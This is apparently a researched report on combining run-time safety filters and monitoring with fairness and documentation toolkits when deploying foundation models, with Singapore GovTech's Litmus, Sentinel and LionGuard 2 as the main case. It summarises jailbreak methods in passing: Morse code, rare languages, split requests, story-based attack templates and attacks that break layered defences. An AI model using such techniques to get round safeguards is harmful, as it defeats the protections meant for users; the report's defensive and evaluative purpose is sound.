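# Combining Technical Safety Controls with Responsible-AI Toolkits When Deploying Foundation Models

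## What technical controls and responsible-AI toolkits are, and where they meet

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many uses. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots and the models that generate images. Organisations that deploy foundation models use two sets of tools to limit the harm the models do. Technical controls act on the running system and are filters that block certain requests or answers, monitoring, and access restrictions (rules on who may use a model or one of its capabilities). Responsible-AI toolkits are software, checklists and templates for assessing and documenting a system's fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability.

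Technical controls and responsible-AI toolkits are both part of the deployment pipeline, which covers the steps from choosing a model to running it for users, including assessment, testing, release, operation and review. Technical controls are applied during operation, while most toolkits are used earlier. Experts on one often don't cover the other. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence on AI risks with more than 100 contributors, describes filters and monitoring at length. It leaves out bias and privacy, which the first edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. An organisation that has to address both subjects must therefore combine the guidance on each itself.

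### One request through a deployed chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on a model rented from a developer. A parent asks it how much paracetamol would be dangerous for a small child. The question is harmless, and urgent if the child has just drunk the whole bottle, but a person planning self-harm might type something similar.

Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards into three categories: making the model itself safer, monitoring and controlling the system while it runs, and tracing models and their outputs in the wider world, for example with watermarks. Most of what happens to the parent's question falls under monitoring and control. The login is an exception, because Bengio and colleagues treat access control and user vetting as general practices for reducing risk, along with acceptable-use policies and staged releases.

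A login lets the pharmacy block banned accounts, limit how many questions each account may ask, and reserve some functions for people it has vetted. But the pharmacy can't tell from a login what someone with a valid account will ask next. A login also works only where the company controls access to the model. Anyone can freely download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine with no login, filter or log.

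The input filter runs next. A guardrail is any run-time check around a model that can block, change or redirect an input or output. A safety filter is a guardrail that classifies content as allowed or not, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. If the filter gives the parent's message a score of 0.6 for self-harm and the pharmacy has set the threshold at 0.7, the message passes. A threshold of 0.5 would stop more messages from people in real danger, but it would also stop this one. No threshold removes that trade-off, though a better classifier reduces it.

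Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though filters require extra computing and are vulnerable to some attacks. People have bypassed AI systems' safeguards by writing requests in Morse code or in languages that are rare in the training data, or by splitting a request into parts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. A filter that checks one message at a time has little evidence of misuse in either conversation. Many leading models now resist most known attacks, but new attacks keep appearing.

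The message then reaches the model. Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, partly through adversarial training, in which the developer constructs attacks and trains the model to withstand them. This training belongs to the category of making the model safer, and the pharmacy, as a tenant, uses the model as supplied. In a November 2025 update to the first edition of the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cited developers' figures on prompt injection, meaning inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Success rates had fallen over time, but an attacker with ten attempts still got through about half the time.

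An output filter checks the model's answer before the parent sees it. Unlike an input filter, it can stop a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. It can also block a good answer, such as a reply that gives the toxic dose by body weight and the number of a poisons line, because the reply contains the kind of detail that a self-harm filter screens for.

The system writes the request, the scores and the answer to a log. Logging is only part of monitoring, which also requires reviewing the records to detect problems and trigger a response. Unlike a filter, monitoring covers many messages, so it can reveal patterns that no single message shows, such as twenty variants of one question from one account. According to Bengio and colleagues, such monitoring helps a developer cut off malicious users, but some misuse remains hard to detect, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers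 who are testing the system's safety.

The last control is human review. A person can weigh context in a way a filter cannot, and Bengio and colleagues consider human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses. They also note that people are slow and tend to trust automated systems too much, which is known as automation bias. Nobody can approve every answer in a chat service with millions of users, so the pharmacy's reviewer will read a sample, or the flagged cases, afterwards. If the filter wrongly blocked the parent's question, the reviewer may not find out until the next morning.

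Because each of these controls sometimes fails, developers stack them, a practice known as defence in depth. A request that gets past one layer meets another, but this only helps if the layers fail in different ways. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites research in which attacks built to break each layer in turn defeated the whole stack. Each added filter also makes it more likely that harmless requests will be wrongly blocked. There is still little evidence on how well safeguards perform across the range of real uses, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose, so the pharmacy cannot simply look up how its filter will treat its own customers.

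### The main kinds of toolkit

A fairness metric measures how differently a system treats people. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) divides definitions of fairness into individual fairness, where similar people should get similar results, and group fairness, where an auditor compares rates between groups, such as the share of each group's applicants who get a loan. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are free toolkits that compute such metrics and supply algorithms for narrowing the gaps. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) describes one AI Fairness 360 method, re-weighting, in which a developer gives some training examples more influence than others. A company that rents its model cannot do this because it has no access to the training, but it can still measure fairness and use post-processing, which adjusts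 a finished model's outputs.

The software for language models is more scattered. Zhang, Larionov and colleagues (2026) found in *FairLMs* that existing packages each covered part of the work, and built a library that puts 33 metrics and 14 mitigation methods behind one interface. They combined the two because a developer who changes a model to make it fairer must measure it again with the same metrics to find out whether the change helped.

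Explanation methods try to show why a model produced a particular output. IBM's AI Explainability 360 offers several. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to credit each part of the input with its average contribution to the output, across all the orders in which the parts could be added. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the result. For the pharmacy's filter, SHAP might show that the word "dangerous" raised the score most, and a counterfactual might show that "safe dose" would have scored lower than "dangerous dose". Fairness metrics and explanation methods are used mainly in the testing step, and explanations are useful again in review, when someone has to account for a decision.

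An impact assessment comes earlier, ideally before the team commits to a model. The team writes down whom the system could affect, in what ways and how badly, then ranks these effects. The EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems. The pharmacy's assessment should record that the chatbot could help a person take an overdose and that it could leave a frightened parent without an answer.

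Developers publish documentation with a release. A model card briefly describes what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it falls short. A system card is a longer report on tests, limits and safeguards that developers now publish with major models. The pharmacy reads these when it chooses a model and should produce similar documentation for the chatbot it builds.

Some guidance already covers both sets of tools. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, lists recommended practices by stage in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. For specialised models, the practices before release include fairness and interpretability tests, documentation for developers who build on the model, and safeguards against unsafe use. Monitoring follows after release. The guidance lists these practices separately, and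 a company could adopt them all without running a fairness test on a safeguard.

Companies use responsible-AI toolkits, but practitioners' skill has not kept up with adoption. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. Studies before 2022 repeatedly found that practitioners barely knew the fairness and explanation toolkits, but since 2023 many have been using and adapting them in their daily work. Some practitioners deleted the column for sex and assumed this had removed the bias. Others ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then declared the model fair using the ones they picked. The review is good evidence about adoption but much weaker evidence about results, because 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

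### What the Carnegie Mellon review found

The best count of how many such tools anyone has checked comes from *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, by Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University. They searched the academic databases Google Scholar and Scopus for combinations of terms such as "responsible AI" and "AI auditing". They took the top 100 results for each combination, which gave 1,313 papers after they removed duplicates. They also went through the tools in five earlier reviews. Many papers were about other subjects, such as using AI to audit company accounts, and dropping those left 416.

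The next round of screening was stricter and kept only tools that were built for responsible AI, came with a concrete method such as code or a questionnaire, and made clear who should use them or at which stage. It excluded statements of principle, tools for governments, and very narrow tools, such as those for a single type of model at one stage, which left 226 tools.

Kuehnert and colleagues placed each tool in a grid by role and stage. The six roles are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. The nine stages run from value proposition (whether the system is worth building) through data collection, modelling and testing to deployment and monitoring. Two of them first labelled the same small sample independently. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement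 expected by chance.

Only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) came with any mention that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness. (The paper gives 151 for the rest, but 226 minus 82 is 144.) Even an invented case study counted as a check, and model cards were included on the basis of two. But the count leaves out later checks by outsiders, so some of the other tools may have better evidence behind them than the figure suggests.

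The 82 tools with some evidence of a check mostly address building the model. Statistical modelling is covered by 59.8% of them and data processing by 53.7%, compared with 26.8% for monitoring and 23.2% (19 tools) for deployment. A tool can address several stages. Developers are the audience for 78.0% of the tools, and impacted communities for 9.8%.

Kuehnert and colleagues also name deployers among the neglected groups. They define deployers as the people who test a model beyond its training data, pilot it and fit it into existing systems, such as auditors, impact assessors and system integrators. The evidence of neglect is less clear for deployers than for the deployment stage, because Kuehnert and colleagues also found many tools that serve developers and deployers together. They filed each tool under the stage it addresses rather than the stage at which people use it, so a model card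 counts under statistical modelling even when a customer reads it after release. Some help for deployers is therefore listed under stages other than deployment.

A model can pass its fairness test in the laboratory while the service around it treats people unequally. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of a child-abuse hotline where call workers differed in how they used the same algorithm's output, with senior staff more likely to send a case on for investigation. Likewise, if the pharmacy tests only the model behind its chatbot, it will miss a filter in front of the model that turns some customers away.

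### Four points where the two sets can meet

Teams can use an assessment to decide what a filter blocks, documentation to record the controls and their limits, logs to inform later assessments, and a fairness metric to test the filter.

An assessment informs a filter through a risk taxonomy, which lists and defines the harms the organisation tests for and filters. The pharmacy's assessment named two harms, an overdose and a parent's question going unanswered. Stricter filtering reduces the risk of the first but increases the risk of the second. An engineer can therefore see that a general self-harm category is too broad here and that questions about a child's accidental overdose need their own rule. Without the taxonomy, the pharmacy uses its supplier's default categories and thresholds instead of applying its own assessment.

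Documentation carries information the other way, from the controls to the people who rely on them. A useful card for the chatbot would list the filters in use, their thresholds, the languages they were tested in, and the error rates found. Companies should limit how much of this they publish because attackers can read it too, and Partnership on AI accordingly recommends being open about safeguards while protecting their integrity. A bigger weakness is that few organisations check what they have written. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management, which found that few systematically tested whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

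Logs can supply that test by showing how often incidents occur and of what kind, which assessors have to guess before launch. Here too the link is often missing. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which even leading firms lacked a system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. Reviewers also need a sample of the messages that passed, because a log of blocked messages alone can reveal wrong blocks but not the harmful messages that got through. Keeping that sample means storing customers' questions about their health, so it falls under the privacy part of the assessment.

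The remaining link, from fairness metric to filter, is a good technical fit. A safety filter has only two results, flagged or not flagged, and group fairness metrics work well for systems of that kind. They may not work well for the chatbot behind the filter. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to say what fair output from a generative model would be, given the endless range of possible answers and the uncertainty about who is affected.

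In a hypothetical test, an auditor runs 10,000 harmless prompts through a filter, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups might be speakers of two dialects. The filter wrongly flags 90 prompts from A and 50 from B. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, is therefore 1% for A and 5% for B. The overall rate is 140 in 10,000, or 1.4%. It looks reassuring because A supplies nine tenths of the prompts, but it hides the fivefold gap between the groups. Audits have measured gaps of this general kind in real filters.

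Two more measures require a test that includes harmful prompts. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that a filter correctly flags. Demographic parity compares how often a system flags each group, whether or not the flags are correct. Suppose the auditor adds 1,000 harmful prompts from A and 60 from B, and the filter catches 90% of each set.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 9,000 | 1,000 |
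| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 54 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all prompts flagged | 9.9% | 9.8% |

The filter looks almost perfectly even by demographic parity because group A's larger share of harmful prompts offsets its smaller share of wrong flags. The true positive rates also match. Only the false positive rate shows that a harmless user in group B is five times as likely to be blocked. Demographic parity is still popular because computing it doesn't require labeling which prompts were harmful.

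Fan and Wang (2026) stress in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* that a gap measured in a test is also only an estimate of the gap in use. If the auditor had only 20 harmless prompts from group B, a single wrong flag would produce the same 5%. A filter with a true rate of 1% would wrongly flag at least one of the 20 prompts about 18% of the time by chance. With 50 wrong flags in 1,000 prompts, chance would not be a plausible explanation. A toolkit such as Fairlearn can report the gap, perhaps with a confidence interval, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Fan and Wang propose a rule that weighs the size of the gap, its uncertainty, the number of cases in the smaller group and the costs of acting or waiting, and recommends one of four responses: fix the system, collect more data, keep watching, or do nothing for now. In their simulations, the rule cut the average cost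 of decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone, but they have not yet shown this in a live service.

Other engineers would automate the decision. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) contrasts AI Fairness 360, which produces reports for people to review, with a release process that automatically blocks any model that fails a preset fairness criterion and starts retraining it. The check takes 41 seconds per model run. The pharmacy could run the same kind of check before releasing each new version of its filter. But unless the criterion accounts for sample size, the check will treat one stray flag in 20 the same as 50 in 1,000.

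## Singapore's government platform for testing and filtering AI applications

AI Guardian is a set of tools from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) that public agencies use to test AI applications before release and to filter their inputs and outputs afterwards. It is the most complete public example of a pipeline that connects written guidance on responsible AI to technical controls. GovTech has published a good deal about how the tools work but much less about how well they perform in live services.

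### The Playbook, Litmus and Sentinel

GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) lists six principles for AI in government: safety, fairness, robustness, security and privacy, explainability, and transparency. It recommends that agencies start with the Responsible AI Playbook, then test their applications with Litmus, and then add Sentinel's guardrails before going live.

In the Playbook, a technical guide for government developers, GovTech explains ideas such as fairness and interpretability and recommends tests and guardrails. The digital ministry issues broader rules on AI in circulars, and the Cyber Security Agency provides security advice, so developers can't treat the Playbook as a full list of their duties. In the Playbook's chapter on filters, *Overview of Guardrails*, the sections on invented facts and irrelevant answers are marked as still under development.

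Litmus sends hostile prompts to an application and reports how often it responds unsafely. According to the United Nations Development Programme's article *Responsible AI* (2025), Litmus can test both an underlying model and the application an agency has built on it. Testing the model alone isn't enough. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), GovTech's paper on its testing method, cites studies in which models became less safe after developers trained them further on harmless data or connected them to a store of documents. Small changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, could have the same effect.

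Sentinel is a service that other government software can call to check a piece of text. GovTech lists five guardrails for it in the Playbook. LionGuard looks for harmful content in the Singapore context, PromptGuard for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and Off-Topic for questions outside the application's purpose. Cloak finds personal data. The fifth, marked "coming soon", is meant to catch answers that reveal the system prompt.

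### How GovTech chose the risks

Litmus grew out of tests that Goh and colleagues built around a risk taxonomy, and GovTech's current version of LionGuard uses part of the same taxonomy. Goh and colleagues recommend that an organisation build its own taxonomy by starting from existing lists of AI risks and from relevant law, then asking how each risk would appear in its services. In their example, a maker of aircraft parts should worry more about wrong technical answers than about hateful text, while a company with a companion chatbot has the opposite priorities. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff then check the list for gaps.

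To stay usable, the taxonomy should cover concrete harms that happen today, split a category only where the parts need different responses, and take definitions from the law where possible. GovTech's definition of hateful text, for instance, uses the characteristics that Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act protects, such as age, nationality and sex.

| Branch | Categories | Why a government agency cares |
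|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hateful, insults, sexual, physical violence, self-harm, other misconduct | Psychological harm to users, damage to the agency's reputation |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial, medical | People may act on unqualified advice because it comes from the government |
| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, policies on race and religion | The public service has to stay apolitical |

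Four of the categories have two levels of severity. The self-harm category separates suicidal thoughts from imminent or ongoing action, and the hateful text category separates discriminatory remarks from calls for violence. Goh and colleagues suggest that a user might get a warning for a discriminatory remark and an immediate ban for outright hate speech.

A principle such as "safety" has to be broken into categories before anyone can test for it. When a category has a definition and sample prompts, testers can write more prompts of the same kind and engineers can train a classifier to recognise them. If both use the same definition, a bad test result under "self-harm" shows which filter should help. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) adopted the taxonomy for this purpose in *LIONGUARD 2*, the second version of LionGuard.

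However, the match is complete only for the first branch. LionGuard 2 covers the six kinds of undesirable content but neither of the other branches, and the Playbook's list of Sentinel guardrails has no dedicated filter for advice or politics. The Playbook still describes the first LionGuard, which had seven categories, including "harassment" and "toxic", so a developer who follows it will find different labels in LionGuard 2.

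The taxonomy covers fairness only narrowly. The hateful category catches insulting text about a group, but no category covers a chatbot that gives one group worse answers than another. GovTech deals with fairness separately in its *Responsible AI Benchmark*, which publicly compares models on fairness, safety and robustness. The safety test measures how often models refuse harmful local prompts while acting in four roles, including career adviser and physics tutor.

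### One chatbot from risk list to live filter

Suppose a Singapore agency builds a chatbot to answer parents' questions about childcare subsidies. The team first chooses which categories apply. All six kinds of undesirable content do, and so does medical advice, because parents will ask about sick children.

Whether to test for financial advice is a harder decision, because GovTech defines it as text about financial topics, including personal finance, which covers the subsidy itself. Goh and colleagues would let a chatbot that teaches biology skip the medical tests, since it is supposed to answer medical questions. By the same logic, this agency could skip the financial tests, but then it wouldn't discover if its chatbot also recommended shares. The agency would do better to write a few financial prompts of its own, which Litmus allows.

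The team then gives Litmus an API, a connection through which it can send questions to the application and receive answers. Litmus treats the application as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so it tests the model, the system prompt, the subsidy documents and any filters together, as a parent would use them. According to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* for Litmus, a team can also connect the service to its release software so that the tests run with every code change or deployment. Even a one-line change to the system prompt then produces a new set of results.

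The main result is a safety score, the share of prompts that received a safe response. Suppose the agency runs 1,000 prompts, 100 of which ask for medical advice. The chatbot responds safely to 890 of the other 900 but to only 60 of the medical ones. Its overall score is 95%, but its medical score is 60%. The team needs the breakdown by category to see that the chatbot is giving dosage advice.

GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) says such results help in deciding which guardrails an application needs. Off-Topic might work here because it compares each question with the system prompt, and a question about paracetamol has little to do with subsidies. LionGuard wouldn't help, since it doesn't cover medical advice. But GovTech warns that simple off-topic classifiers reject many valid questions, which is why it trained its own. The agency would want to check that a parent can still ask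 whether a month in hospital affects a child's subsidy. It might also change the system prompt so that the chatbot itself declines medical questions.

Once the chatbot is running, it sends each message to Sentinel's validation endpoint, the web address that receives text for checking, with a list of the guardrails to apply. GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024), another part of the Playbook, gives a sample request with the text "repeat water non-stop". On a scale from 0 to 1, PromptGuard scores it 0.98 for a jailbreak and Off-Topic scores it 0.29. LionGuard, a content filter, gives it 0 in every category, so an agency using only that filter would have let the message through.

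In this example, Sentinel returns scores, and the agency's own software has to act on them using thresholds the agency can set. It would probably block a message that scores 0.98 for a jailbreak and redirect a medical question to a public health page. A parent who writes that there seems to be no end to this, and that it might be better to be gone, needs a person or a crisis line, and the agency can escalate that message only if someone is available to receive it. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that GovTech and the Public Service Division said their new information chatbot was not a replacement for helplines or officers.

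Sentinel can check the chatbot's answer in the same way before the parent sees it. The team can then run Litmus again with the guardrails on and see whether the medical score has risen. This second run is the most useful part of the design because it measures the guardrails' effect with the same test that showed they were needed.

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers can use LionGuard 2 to grade test answers as well as to filter live ones. An agency that did both would miss the filter's mistakes. If LionGuard 2 failed to recognise a harmful answer in Tamil, the filter would let it pass and the test would count it as safe.

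### The 2025 pilot

Before GovTech built Litmus as a service, Goh and colleagues tried the method on two chatbots that were about to open to the public. They put together 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates, which are ready-made texts that wrap a harmful request in, for example, a story about a model without rules. This gave 33,600 harder prompts, 21 for each basic one.

GovTech wanted prompts that reflect how Singaporeans speak, so it included examples that a benchmark written in America would not contain. Some are in Singlish, the local English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, and one asks for a supplier of "kpods", a local term for drug-laced vapes.

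Free text is difficult to grade because there is no single correct answer to compare it with. Goh and colleagues considered ready-made safety classifiers, but these can miss an organisation's own requirements. For example, a classifier would pass a kind and sensible reply from a shop's refund chatbot to a customer who mentions self-harm, but the shop may have decided for legal reasons that the chatbot must not respond to such messages at all. The team therefore used refusals as a stand-in for safety. They had a language model judge the responses because the two chatbots refused in different ways, and searching for phrases like "I am sorry" would have worked poorly.

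Counting refusals makes the test easy to automate, but because every prompt is an attack or an unwanted request, a chatbot that refused to answer anything would score 100%. Refusing may also be the less safe response to a person in distress. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that safety scores don't measure usefulness and that organisations must test it separately. Adding harmless prompts would show how often a chatbot wrongly refuses (the false positive rate), but the published pilot has none.

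Goh and colleagues report that the tests exposed problems early enough for the teams to fix them before launch, and that the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident. But they didn't publish either chatbot's safety scores from before or after the fixes, the difference in results between basic and harder prompts, or how often the judge agreed with human graders, which they advise others to check. The pilot is good evidence that a government team can run 35,200 prompts through two real applications, but readers can't verify its effect on safety without these results.

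### LionGuard 2

Tan and colleagues disclose far more about the filter, LionGuard 2, which works in two stages. First, an OpenAI model turns the text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. A small classifier then uses the list to estimate how likely the text is to be harmful.

The classifier has several outputs, called heads. One scores whether the text is safe or unsafe overall, and six others cover the categories of undesirable content. Where a category has two levels of severity, its head is ordinal, meaning it treats the levels as ordered. It estimates the probability that the text reaches at least level 1 and the probability that it reaches level 2, which can never be higher than the first. For example, a remark might score 0.8 for discriminatory speech (level 1) and 0.3 for hate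 speech (level 2), and an agency could respond by warning the user rather than imposing a ban.

Only the small classifier needs training. It is 3.2 megabytes, and the team can retrain it on an ordinary processor in under two minutes. Tan and colleagues trained an early version and LlamaGuard 3, an open filter from Meta roughly ten thousand times larger, on Singlish text and compared them. LlamaGuard 3 took 16 hours to train on a specialised chip. It scored four points higher than the classifier on one Singlish benchmark and slightly lower on the team's own test set.

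The training set has 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singapore forums. To label them cheaply, Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six human annotators and chose the three that agreed most with the annotators. They kept a text only if all three models gave it the same label. This removes errors, but also the borderline cases that a filter will have to classify in use.

Classifiers performed much better when trained on local text. One trained only on Singapore comments reached an average F1 score of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for one trained only on public English datasets. Training on both gave 81.5%.

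The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, with recall, also called the true positive rate. It runs from 0 to 100, and a high score requires both to be high. But filters with very different faults can get the same score. On a test with 100 harmful texts, a filter that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless texts scores 80, and so does a filter that catches 67 and wrongly flags none.

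Tan and colleagues tested LionGuard 2 on 17 datasets: three Singapore benchmarks in four languages each, four general English sets and a set of their own. They compared it with six other filters from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The table gives LionGuard 2's F1 score on the Singapore benchmarks, followed by the best score among the other six filters.

| Language | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
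|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 88.1 / 69.6 | 98.8 / 89.6 | 99.7 / 94.7 |
| Chinese | 87.8 / 74.0 | 97.4 / 89.3 | 99.2 / 92.0 |
| Malay | 78.4 / 69.7 | 92.1 / 79.1 | 98.2 / 90.8 |
| Tamil | 66.6 / 73.4 | 64.5 / 75.3 | 71.5 / 87.6 |

(The paper's own tables disagree about which RabakBench score belongs to Chinese and which to Malay. The order here follows Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, a report for the news site GovInsider.)

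LionGuard 2 clearly outperforms the systems it was compared with in three languages, but it is outperformed in Tamil on every benchmark. Its training data contained almost no Chinese, Malay or Tamil apart from words mixed into Singlish, so the filter relies on its embedding model to carry over what it learned. This worked for Chinese and Malay, but every embedding model the team tried was weak in Tamil. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments made results much worse, lowering the RabakBench score for Tamil from 66.5 to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translation model softened the insults or missed their context.

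Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, so the filter's weaker performance in Tamil is a fairness problem in a tool that GovTech presents as support for fairness. The F1 score doesn't show whether the filter lets through more harmful Tamil text or blocks more harmless Tamil messages, and an agency would respond differently to each. False positive rates for each language would show which is happening.

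The wins also count for somewhat less because the same four researchers built both LionGuard 2 and RabakBench around the same taxonomy, while the other companies designed their filters around different definitions of harm. LionGuard 2 has less of an advantage on the general English sets. On one from OpenAI, it scored 70.5, below all six competitors. It caught everything in SimpleSafetyTests, but that set contains only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged every message would have done as well.

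Scores for individual categories are much lower, ranging from about 30 to 70 across all the filters compared. This matters for the childcare chatbot, which needs to know that a message is about self-harm before it can send the parent to a crisis line. A single safe-or-unsafe flag would only let it block the message. In about 4% of cases, the overall head and the category heads also disagree on whether a text is safe.

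Agencies also depend on OpenAI. If OpenAI changes the embedding model, GovTech may have to retrain the classifier and repeat the tests. The published scores apply only to a threshold of 0.5. Sentinel lets agencies choose another threshold to suit their users, but they then have to measure the error rates themselves.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Goh and colleagues don't set a pass mark because, they argue, acceptable risk differs between organisations. They recommend using the first results as a baseline, reading the failed cases and deciding whether these are tolerable. This is reasonable for a method meant for many kinds of application, but it leaves the decision to the organisation that wants to launch the chatbot.

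The first of their two warnings about the scores is that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk, because models vary in their answers to the same question, judges make mistakes, and attackers invent new methods. The limited number of prompts adds to the uncertainty. If GovTech had divided its 1,600 basic prompts evenly among the 12 categories, each would have had about 133. An application that handled all 133 safely could still fail on about 2% of similar prompts, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service would fail on about 20 of every 1,000 such messages.

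The other warning is that a poor score doesn't make an application unfit for release, because measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely. Someone logged in under their own name may hesitate to ask a government chatbot for a drug supplier, but a parent worried about a fever will ask the same question with or without a login. Access restrictions can therefore compensate for a poor score on misconduct, but they do little to offset one on medical advice. Litmus can't measure this effect because it sends prompts directly to the application, while a login changes who sends them. An agency that relies on a login should state which failures it is supposed to prevent, and check the logs later.

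Standards from outside GovTech are starting to appear. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore regulator, published a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models, drawing on tests by more than 30 companies and advice from GovTech's experts (IMDA, 2026). In October 2026, the authority also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Accredited testers could give agencies an outside assessment, since GovTech currently writes the guidance, runs the testing platform, supplies the filter and builds some of the government's chatbots.

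### Current status and evidence from live use

Official descriptions of Litmus and Sentinel conflict on whether the services have fully launched. In December 2024, GovTech's Playbook described Sentinel as a closed beta unsuitable for production systems and said a full service would follow in 2025. The chairman's message in GovTech's *Annual Report 2024/2025* lists both services as launched, but UNDP wrote in August 2025 that agencies were piloting them. In November 2026, GovTech's product pages, *Sentinel* and *Litmus*, still labelled both "proof of concept".

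The "proof of concept" labels on GovTech's two product pages are most likely out of date, since the pages were last updated in May 2025 and later evidence points to working services. Tan and colleagues reported in 2025 that LionGuard 2 was running on AI Guardian, where only government applications may call it and GovTech monitors use for signs of abuse. By April 2026, GovTech's PlatformAI was offering agencies approved commercial models with Sentinel's guardrails built in, according to Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*.

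Building Sentinel into PlatformAI probably spreads its use more than any guide could, because agencies that get their models through PlatformAI also get the filters without having to choose them. It is unclear how many agencies do this. Thian cites more than 2,000 digital systems across the government, but that figure includes every kind of system, and most may not use a language model.

The Playbook, the product pages and the two research papers do not report how many messages Sentinel blocks in live use, how many of those blocks are wrong, or what incidents have occurred since launch. In the Playbook, GovTech promised a benchmarking report on Sentinel "soon". Tan and colleagues described plans to monitor LionGuard 2 continuously and retrain it as local language changes, which would let live use inform the next round of tests.

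Tan and colleagues report speed only from a test on a single processor. The embedding step handles about 250 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and the classifier about 15,000. They give a combined speed of about 300, which can't be right, because two steps run in sequence can't be faster than the slower one. At roughly 250 tokens a second, checking a 300-token answer would add more than a second to the parent's wait. Processing texts in batches or storing embeddings for reuse would help, and the live service may be much faster.

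The lack of error figures is the more serious gap, because a filter's benchmark scores can look much better than its daily performance. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In a test set that is half harmful, about 98% of its flags are correct. But a childcare chatbot might receive only 100 harmful messages in 10,000. The same filter would then catch 90 of them and block 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the messages it blocked would be harmless. An agency can check for this by reviewing a sample of blocked messages every week.

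GovTech is extending its controls from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending email. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* describes a planned suite for public officers that will stop agents from deleting files or emailing outsiders and will limit the number of recipients of a message. Automated checks will also look for offensive language in inputs and outputs. The limits on actions address harms that a text filter would miss, such as an agent deleting a folder.

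## TrustyAI and Microsoft: fairness toolkits that added guardrails

GovTech designed its tools for language models from the start. Microsoft and Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, began earlier with toolkits for conventional classifiers, such as the models banks use to approve loans. Both later added guardrails and safety tests for language models, and each now offers fairness tools and filters on one platform. Red Hat customers can set up their release process to block a new version that fails a bias test. Neither company describes a way for a failed bias test to change a filter.

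### TrustyAI from explanations to bias metrics

TrustyAI is an open-source project that began as a library for explaining automated decisions. Geada, Teofili and colleagues built it for business software that combines written rules with machine-learning models, such as credit scoring systems (*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, 2021). The library offers LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. For a refused loan, these show which facts mattered most, how much each contributed, and what change would have led to approval.

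Geada and colleagues had to adapt LIME because the standard version uses a model's training data, and a system of written rules has none. Their version makes small random changes to the loan application. For example, an income of 40,000 varies with a standard deviation of 1%, or 400. These changes may be too small to affect the outcome. A bank's model would refuse every version of a hopeless application, and identical outcomes don't reveal which facts matter. So if no more than a tenth of the altered applications get a positive outcome, the software changes more facts at a time and doubles the number of versions.

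Geada and colleagues tested the explanations on standard benchmarks but chose not to run user studies, which they think tend to measure how plausible an explanation sounds. That concern is reasonable, but they also recommend LIME for customers with no technical knowledge, and only a study with such people could show whether those customers understand its explanations.

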